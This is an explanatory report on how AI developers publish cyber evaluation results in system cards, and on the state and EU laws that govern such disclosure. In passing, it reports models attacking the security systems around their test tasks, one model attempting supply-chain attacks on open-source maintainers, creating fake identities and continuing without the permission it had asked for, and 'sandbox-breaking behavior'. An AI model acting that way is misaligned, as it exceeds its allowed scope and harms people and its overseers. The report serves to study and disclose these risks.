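# Publishing cyber evaluation results in AI system cards

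## What does the cyber section of a system card contain?

In a system card, an AI developer reports how it tested a new model, what the model can do, what harm could follow and what the developer has done about it. OpenAI described its card for the GPT-5.6 models as an account of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before deployment. System cards grew out of the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed as a short document to accompany a trained model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes how the document's role expanded as developers began to use it to justify releases. Some companies still use the name "model card". Google's *Explore a model card* lists the usual contents as a summary of the model, its uses and limitations, the hardware and software used to train it, and the results of evaluations.

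The developer writes the card and normally publishes it with the model. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the same day as Astra, its flagship model, and amended it on three later dates that month. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the November 5 launch announcement for a version of Astra trained for security work, links to that model's card at the top. Cards can be very long. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, mentions having to read "another 244 page system card" for an incremental upgrade. Cyber is a small part of a card, taking up 14 of more than 200 pages in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

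Security teams read the cyber section to learn how soon attackers might automate work that now takes specialists. Governments use it to decide whether to test the model themselves or restrict it. Customers want to know which security tasks the model will refuse, and researchers and forecasters treat the scores as data points on a trend.

The same few terms appear throughout the cyber section. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner did not permit, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to do so. A known vulnerability is one that someone has disclosed. A zero-day is one that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

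### From test score to decision

A cyber section contains test scores, expert judgements, a threshold decision and a description of safeguards. A test score is a measurement such as the share of tasks that the model solved. An expert judgement is a conclusion that security specialists reached after watching the model work on real software or examining what it produced. The threshold decision is the developer's finding on whether the model has reached a level of ability that the developer defined in advance. The description of safeguards covers measures meant to prevent users from misusing that ability, such as trained refusals, automated monitors and limits on who gets access.

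The link between them comes from a policy that the developer wrote earlier. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes the usual arrangement among the Forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Each company names the severe risks it worries about, sets capability thresholds for them, tests its models for evidence that they have reached a threshold, and adds safeguards when they have. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, which is below Critical, if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Other companies set different thresholds. One of Meta's is the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, so "over the threshold" in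 one company's card does not mean the same as in another's.

OpenAI took Astra through these steps in public. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that the company had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, that it could not rule out the Critical level. Although this was weaker than a finding that Astra was Critical, OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Four weeks later, OpenAI stated in the system card that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership judged them sufficient for release.

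The same reasoning can also lead a developer to place a model below a threshold. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical because the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but failed in testing to carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, meaning strongly protected systems.

The parts of a cyber section may not appear in logical order. Anthropic opens its section with mitigations, reports capability tests, and then returns to safeguards, describing how much harmful activity they cover and how well they resist attempts to get around them. Capability tests and safeguard tests measure different things, so a model can improve on both at once. For example, it can become better at writing exploits and also more likely to refuse to write one for an unknown user.

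### The kinds of cyber test

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, that it can reach only by breaking into a vulnerable program or system. OpenAI built a set of 22 such challenges, called Sandbox Bench. In a typical one, the model receives the source code of a program that parses files, plus an isolated copy to attack. CTF tasks are useful because a computer can grade them, but the Frontier Model Forum lists several drawbacks. The model knows exactly what it is looking for, which a real intruder often does not, and developers equip their models with different tools. Solutions to public challenges may also have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination, in which case a success may reflect memory more than skill. The CTF label describes how a test is scored and gives little indication of its difficulty. All but one of the flaws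 in Sandbox Bench, for example, are zero-days in real software, which makes it much harder than a classroom exercise.

Exploit benchmarks test whether the model can turn a known vulnerability into something an attacker could use. ExploitBench, which OpenAI and Anthropic both report, contains 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug, the patch that fixed it and debugging tools. It then tries to progress from triggering a crash to reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and finally to running code of its choice.

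Percentages from two exploit benchmarks can describe quite different amounts of progress because the benchmarks may score partial exploits differently. OpenAI explains that ExploitBench checks for 16 separate, progressively more advanced capabilities and pools what the model showed over five attempts. Running arbitrary code in any one attempt earns full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, the credit is the number of capabilities shown divided by 16, so a model that shows eight gets 50%. The same half-finished exploit would earn nothing on ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 869 known flaws. There the model must run code on a remote target and bring back a flag, and a second AI system checks that it used the intended flaw and no shortcut.

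A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must carry out a multi-step attack, moving from machine to machine. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, ran one such exercise on a mock power plant. The testers told the model almost nothing, according to Dragos's chief AI officer, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The model distinguished the plant's control equipment from the office computers around it, then found two zero-days in the engineering software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that decide when a breaker trips. Ranges are closer to a real intrusion than CTF tasks are, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that they may have no defenders, so a model isn't penalized for making a lot of noise.

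In the remaining kind of test, which has no prepared answer, testers ask the model to find and exploit unreported flaws in real, current software. For Astra, OpenAI had its own experts supervise these searches. They could step in for safety and to validate results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are helper agents that share the work. It produced a working chain of exploits against a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, which a success figure alone would not have shown. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours.

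Searches of this kind can show that a model is able to find unknown vulnerabilities, but they are a poor measure of how often it does. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to identify 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla's classification makes the number more credible, because Mozilla has to fix the flaws. Still, nobody knows how many such flaws Firefox contains, so the result can't be expressed as a percentage, and a later model that finds 40 in the repaired code might be better.

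### Repeated attempts and missing safeguards

Models do not give the same answer every time, so a card has to state how many tries a score is based on. The usual notation is pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 30%, the chance of at least one success in four tries is about 76%.

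The gap between pass@1 and pass@4 shows how much a model's success varies between attempts at the same task. A model that always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures. A model that solves each of the ten half the time also averages 50% at pass@1, but about 94% at pass@4. Irregular, an outside firm that tested Astra, gave OpenAI both kinds of figure for ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59%. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry in private against their own copy of the software, while the average is a better guide to attacks on a live network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

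Safeguards can also lower scores, because a model that refuses to attempt a task scores zero on it, just like one that tries and fails. Developers who want to measure the underlying ability therefore also obtain safeguards-off results, from a version without the refusals or filters that public users encounter. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing before the developer adds safeguards, after adding them, and as close to release as possible.

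Testing with safeguards "off" can mean different things, so a card should state which safeguards the testers removed. Anthropic uses the term "helpful-only" for a version made during training that has no safeguards. It also releases one model under two names. Fable 5.1, for the public, has filters on risky security work. Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has the same weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but looser restrictions. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in its summary, but as having none in its introduction. If the tested version still refused some requests, its scores would be a lower bound on its ability.

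### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Astra card lists two conditions for Critical, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that the model, with no human stepping in, can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems that are in actual use and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity. Exploits that only crash their targets would not meet this condition, nor would a lucky success against one product. The second is that the model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" against hardened targets. This condition does not require a zero-day, so a model could meet it by combining known flaws and stolen passwords in an original way, provided that it planned and completed the operation itself.

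No single benchmark score can show whether a model meets either condition. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in a browser engine running outside the full browser, so even Astra's perfect score does not show that it meets either one. The supervised searches come much closer to the zero-day condition, but OpenAI describes results for one browser and one operating-system kernel, and the condition requires many systems. Irregular's tests covered a wider range and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts reported a working exploit against a hardened kernel. Both reports may be accurate, since the Frontier Model Forum finds little agreement on best practice in security, and therefore on what counts as hardened.

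The card only partly shows how OpenAI weighs this evidence. For most of its biology tests, OpenAI gives an indicative threshold, a score above which it starts to treat the result as a warning, but it gives none for the cyber tests. It lists the evidence and says it believes Astra meets the cyber capability threshold. The plain-language version in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which suggests that the decision rested mainly on the zero-day condition. OpenAI's approach is consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to base such decisions on several evaluations together, though the Forum concedes that it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

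### What a reader needs in order to calibrate

Readers calibrate by adjusting their estimates of present capability, and of its growth, to the observed results. To do this, they need a result, a comparison and enough detail about the method to interpret both. For example, Help Net Security relays OpenAI's figure of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym, which is hard to judge without a comparison. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%, so the gain was 16.4 percentage points.

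ExploitGym supplies the flaw, so the 16.4-point gain is in writing exploits and doesn't measure skill at finding vulnerabilities. How much of the gain comes from the model itself also depends on elicitation, the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers used to bring out its best performance. If the newer model had twice the computing budget, the extra budget would account for some of the gain.

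## What do developers publish, and how has the practice changed?

The first system cards covered cybersecurity only briefly. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, had no cyber scores. Instead, OpenAI summarized the findings of specialists who tried the model. They found that GPT-4 could help draft phishing emails and explain some vulnerabilities but was no better than existing tools at exploiting them. In the card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, OpenAI reported scores on 172 CTF tasks. The model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. These results reveal little about the models of late 2026, but later cards kept reporting scores, which readers can compare from one model to the next more easily than summaries.

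Between those two cards, in December 2023, OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which set out its thresholds in writing. By OpenAI's account, models were then well short of the levels described there. A developer with a written threshold has to state whether each new model meets it, and that decision now comes early in the card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives the High classification in the second paragraph of its introduction, for the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only that February, and by September it had one at Critical.

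Cards also appear more often. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and by late September it had added cards for Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. At this pace, a card's headline claim can go out of date within weeks. On September 1, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Three weeks later, it reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the new card.

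### What eight developers reported in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, examined what eight developers published about models released in 2025. Five reported on cyber risk. The Institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for the three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

The five reports varied greatly in depth. Anthropic wrote about 14 pages on Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering 23 private CTF tasks developed with Irregular and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines developed with Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's nine pages on GPT-5 covered CTF tasks, five cyber-range scenarios and an outside assessment. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of CTF tasks, ranging from undergraduate to professional difficulty, and on eight challenges covering skills such as reconnaissance and operational security. For Llama 4, Meta described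 threat modelling and tasks built around particular capabilities, but the Institute lists no named benchmark and no score.

Google was the only one of the five that the Institute recorded as testing against formal cyber thresholds. It had two, one for autonomous attacks and one for "uplift", meaning help to a human attacker, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached neither. The model did cross an alert threshold, which Google sets below the uplift threshold as an early warning. At that time, Anthropic assessed cyber ability without a formal threshold.

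The Institute's comparison records what a developer wrote, so "Not Mentioned" does not show that DeepSeek ran no cyber tests. It also describes xAI's cyber metrics as qualitative, although xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains two numerical scores. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 correctly answered 79% of the cyber questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and solved 43% of CyBench, a set of 40 CTF-style tasks. These scores cover knowledge and short exercises. xAI's more important conclusion was that Grok 4 remained below a human professional at complete attacks, but it supported this by citing third-party testing without naming the tester or giving a result.

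Anyone can download an open-weight model, so outsiders can test it even if its developer publishes no results. For example, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the security company Semgrep tested how well Z.ai's later GLM-5.2 detects a common web flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user may open a requested record. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, and the best Claude model in the comparison scored 37%. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison cautioned that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at writing exploits. The European developer Mistral was at first even briefer than Meta. Its 2023 card for Mistral 7B Instruct contained instructions for running the model and a warning that it had no moderation mechanisms, but no cyber test.

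### The cards of late 2026

Without production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on the larger ExploitGym.

OpenAI's next card, in November, covered GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decision that both models meet the Critical threshold. In July, a model in the Sol line had been at High. OpenAI thus extended the Critical level beyond the Astra line two and a half months after first assigning it to a model.

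Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the same month. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model again has two names, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organizations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes CVE Rediscovery, a test in which models try to find 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Opus 5.5 ran with its safeguards disabled, so refusals did not widen the gap.

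Anthropic and OpenAI reached different threshold decisions for models with similar benchmark scores. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's model solved 341 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, or about 39%, and that Anthropic placed it below Tier 2. That tier requires a model to run whole cyber operations by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and keep its access by adapting to the defenders. OpenAI's Astra scored about three percentage points higher and was over OpenAI's top cyber threshold. The two companies define their levels differently.

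Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Readers cannot tell from the rising scores or the decision itself. The same objection applies to OpenAI's cyber tests, which have no indicative threshold. Without one, readers can see that the evidence has grown and that the developer has decided, but they cannot predict how much more evidence would change the decision.

The table compares the most recent reports with the older ones described above. The entries for Google, Meta and the Chinese developers come from the Future of Life Institute, so "none listed" means the Institute lists none. Only the first two rows show practice in late 2026.

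| Developer and model | Tests named | Numbers given | Earlier models shown | Safeguards-off testing | Outside testers | Threshold decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Sandbox Bench, expert-led searches | 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5% on ExploitBench | Yes | Irregular and others | Critical |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | CVE Rediscovery, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, Binary Exploitation Benchmark | 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, 341 of 869 on ExploitGym | Opus 5.5, 81.3% on CVE Rediscovery | Yes, for Opus 5.5; Mythos has looser safeguards | UK AI Security Institute, METR, Frontier Design (not all on cyber) | Below Tier 2 |
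| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | InterCode-CTF, in-house CTF tasks, Hack the Box, key skills benchmark | Benchmark results | Model baselines | None listed | None listed | Below both cyber levels; alert threshold crossed |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | No named benchmark | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | WMDP Cyber, CyBench | 79% and 43% | None | Yes | Unnamed third party | No formal level |
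| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max (2025) | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (2023) | None | None | None | None | None | None |

A name in the outside-testers column does not show that the tester checked a particular cyber score or tested the released model. For example, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, but the findings that Mowshowitz quotes concern AI research, not cyberattacks. Anthropic also stated that the version METR received was stronger at AI research than the one it released.

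### Three announcements about Astra

OpenAI made its first public statement about Astra's cyber ability on August 7, almost four weeks before it published the card. It said it could not rule out the Critical level but gave no score. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. In the same statement, OpenAI said it planned to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model, and to give outside testers recommended security controls for riskier work.

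Readers could hardly judge from the notice how serious the concern was, but it was a useful warning about a model that nobody outside the company could yet try. It also showed that a developer can disclose a concern before finishing its measurements.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra meets the threshold, and published the first results, including the perfect ExploitBench score. Because Astra might have seen the benchmark's older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 severe flaws in the same browser engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. On this newer set, Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens, the units of text a model generates. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in one of its exploit chains.

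The second test makes memorization a less likely explanation. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's documentation gives Astra's training cutoff as April 30, 2026. All 20 flaws became public after that date. However, the set is small and covers a single program. OpenAI also noted that the results reflect Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved security work, not the default version that ordinary users get.

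The September 1 notice also described expert-led work. Astra had built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to confine web content, and ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

Two days later, the card added details that made the evidence easier to weigh, including the conditions of the browser search and Irregular's report that it had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The September 1 summary of the expert-led work included none of these qualifications. Someone who read only the notice would have known the decision and the strongest evidence for it, but not the main evidence against it.

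OpenAI also published some safeguard results on September 1, which don't measure how well Astra can write an exploit. In a set of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard exploit tasks and checked whether they attacked surrounding security systems instead of the assigned target. Sol did so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

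### Late, missing and revised cards

Developers sometimes release a model before its card, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card several weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Its card is marked "last updated" August 20, so xAI may have published an earlier version.

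The explanations from Google and OpenAI both rely on a category that the developer assigns. People could use Gemini 2.5 Pro during its "experimental" period, and that label did not make the model less useful to an attacker. The argument about GPT-4.1 is stronger, since a model weaker than one already on the market probably adds little risk. But outsiders cannot verify that it is weaker without a published comparison.

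Developers that publish a system card on time often find errors in it afterwards. Anthropic revised the Mythos Preview card one day after publication. It corrected findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside organization, and removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from the older Opus 4.6. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures that had the wrong model name and changed which setting the card reported as Fable 5's best on a business simulation.

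Some revisions follow a change in the product. In the same June update, Anthropic rewrote its description of the safeguards on work to develop advanced language models to say that certain requests are handed to an Opus model instead. Users would no longer encounter the safeguards described in the first version of the card, so readers would need the new text to assess protection. They could still use the old scores to assess the model's underlying ability.

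The Astra card changed more, and over a longer period. OpenAI lists six changes in September 2026 and did not describe any of them as a correction to Astra's cyber results. On September 9, it explained how the test with decoy targets, in which Astra had made no attempts, related to the model's training and to the earlier break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also added, eight days after publicizing the result of zero attempts, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

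On September 9, OpenAI also removed a chart comparing models, "to reduce confusion". On September 22, it corrected its scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had run the earlier evaluation with the wrong configuration. The wrong scores had been public for nearly three weeks. A similar mistake in a cyber test could distort a comparison before anyone noticed it, and someone reading only the current page would need the change log to learn what had happened.

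In other entries, OpenAI added information to the card about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and later about dots, a set of always-on agents powered by Astra. It also updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so the card now contains two sets of results for the same model. Anyone who cites a card as evidence should therefore record the version date as well as the model name.

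### Results that appear elsewhere

A system card can also become incomplete when the model improves but keeps the same name. In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed AISI's two cyber ranges, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. No model had completed the second range before. The April card therefore no longer fully described what "Mythos Preview" could do.

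AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder range called Zero Energy, a small simulated company network with no attack path planted in advance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The tested models lacked the public versions' guardrails.

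However, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error by the researchers gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The result is strong evidence that the models can take over a network from a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. Readers can make this distinction because AISI disclosed the error. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately.

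Developers also put important conclusions in their other documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers company-wide risks, includes notes on unreleased models and has a section on what Anthropic redacts. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic referred readers to that report for its reasons for raising its assessment of risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. The card itself gives only a short explanation of the new rating.

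Developers may also disclose risk decisions in stock-market filings. According to Mowshowitz, the day after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it disclosed in an update to its S-1, the document for a planned share offering, that it had met its threshold for AI research and development. The company based this determination on what it expected from future models, and the Mythos 5.2 card had recorded no such finding. The threshold was not a cyber one, but the case shows that a developer's latest card may not contain its latest risk decision.

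Some outside reviews become public only through an executive's remarks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had requested no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. His statement concerns safeguards and includes no test result that readers could use to adjust their estimate of the model's ability.

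### Reasons for publishing and the charge of advertising

Developers give several reasons for publishing. In August, OpenAI wrote that the public and the safety and security communities should know about a potential shift in capabilities. xAI argued that transparency helps developers coordinate on safety, governments write sensible laws and the public keep up with benefits and risks. Laws in some places now also require developers to publish. Sales are another reason, though developers do not list it. A very high score on an attack benchmark is cause for governments to worry, but it is also evidence to customers that the model is exceptionally good at a difficult kind of programming.

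OpenAI first presented the new model's perfect ExploitBench score as part of the case for tighter controls. Two days later, its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included the score in its opening paragraphs alongside results in mathematics and reasoning, presenting ExploitBench as another test the model had mastered.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* accepts that Astra's cyber skills far exceed those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but criticises OpenAI for promoting Astra in this announcement as better behaved while leaving out independent findings to the contrary. In simulations, Astra had attempted attacks on the people who maintain open-source software, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and continued though no human had given it. OpenAI did disclose those findings in the card, so the criticism by Socket, a software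 security company, is that the announcement, which had a larger audience, left them out. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have got a more favourable picture of the model's behaviour than the card supports.

The launch of Mythos 5.2 also came with praise that is hard to verify. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, who found that the model had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's "vulnerability discovery metrics", but the quotation does not define those metrics. Anthropic also relayed an unnamed security firm's claim that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm had tested. Both statements may well be accurate, and Mozilla has direct experience of the bugs in its own browser. But neither includes the number of bugs, the computing budget or the code searched, which a reader would need to compare the result with a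 later one.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its abilities, but some critics called its reported cyber skills marketing hype. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) set out to compile all the public evidence. Shah thinks AISI's tests count against the strongest versions of the criticism, but places the truth somewhere between hype and a major shift. The model's success in two simulated networks during those tests makes it less likely that the capability was invented for publicity. Anthropic could still have exaggerated its other claims, because that success does not confirm every result found in real software.

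ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, provides another outside check. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that in the first results, Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, achieved full code execution on 21 of 41 flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two. Seunghyun Lee, a co-author who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the Mythos transcripts one by one and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. This is milder than "too dangerous to release", but it still attributes scarce expertise to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI paid for the researchers' model access with credits, and the Mythos run cost about $36,000. The researchers stated that they did the analysis independently.

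Restricting a powerful model also has disadvantages for the developer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the launch safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work. A company seeking only publicity could have promoted the score without accepting these delays. But developers can also sell restricted access. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2's bug-finding through Claude Security, a service that scans customers' code. Its customers include enterprises outside Anthropic's verification programme. This commercial motive gives readers a reason to discount adjectives and selected testimonials, but it has much less bearing on a score that outsiders obtained on a test they built themselves.

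## Are developers required to publish cyber results?

In some places developers must publish a summary of what they found, but no law discussed here requires them to publish a benchmark score. A developer can have a duty to test, to report or to publish without having the other two. A duty to test requires it to find out what its model can do, a duty to report requires it to tell an authority what it found, usually in confidence, and a duty to publish requires it to make the findings public.

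### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

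Any frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time of release. The report contains basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its own framework. A system card with this information counts as the report.

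SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a written policy, or framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that describes how it sets capability thresholds and assesses models against them. The developer must follow its framework, so if the framework includes exploit tests, the developer has to run them. The law itself prescribes no cyber test and doesn't mention benchmarks, numbers of attempts or comparisons with earlier models.

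SB 53's requirements for safeguards are also loose. A developer must describe in its framework how it applies safeguards and uses outsiders to check them, and it must list general restrictions on use in its report for each model. The law does not separately require the developer to publish the results of attempts to get around those safeguards.

The California Legislature limited catastrophic risk to risks involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It included cyberattacks only if a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition also covers expert-level help to a human with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not with hacking. A model that makes human attackers far more productive could therefore reach a company's own threshold and still fall outside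 the legal definition.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The duty to publish begins only when the developer makes the model available to others for use, and giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, the publication rule did not yet require a report on the model.

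A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish the basic report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the act, bringing it closer to California's law, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The two laws now have the same computing and revenue thresholds and require the same contents in transparency reports. Penalties under the RAISE Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

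The main difference is that New York has a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so New York could ask for more detail without passing another law. It is unclear whether this power extends to benchmark scores. The act's examples are information after safety incidents, plans for sharing information and copies of frameworks, but the list is not exhaustive.

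The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again uses California's thresholds and list of summaries, with New York's penalties. It adds that the summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but this requirement covers only their format, so a single vague sentence could meet it.

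The annual audit, which starts in 2028, is a bigger change. A large developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in it and provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Akerman, another law firm, points out that California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. The Illinois auditor does check compliance, but the act doesn't require it to rerun the tests.

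It is unclear when developers must start publishing in Illinois. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its subsection on transparency reports sets no later date. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the act, puts transparency reporting in 2028, possibly because the summaries must cover assessments made under the developer's framework, which Illinois doesn't require until 2028. The more natural reading is that a developer that already has a framework, as California requires, must publish from 2027.

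### The European Union

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers must also keep documentation, including evaluation results, for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

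These documents are not public. In *Transparency, copyright, security*, the law firm Kennedys distinguishes between the documentation developers must give the AI Office, the information they must give companies that build on a model, and what they must publish. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training content, but not cyber results.

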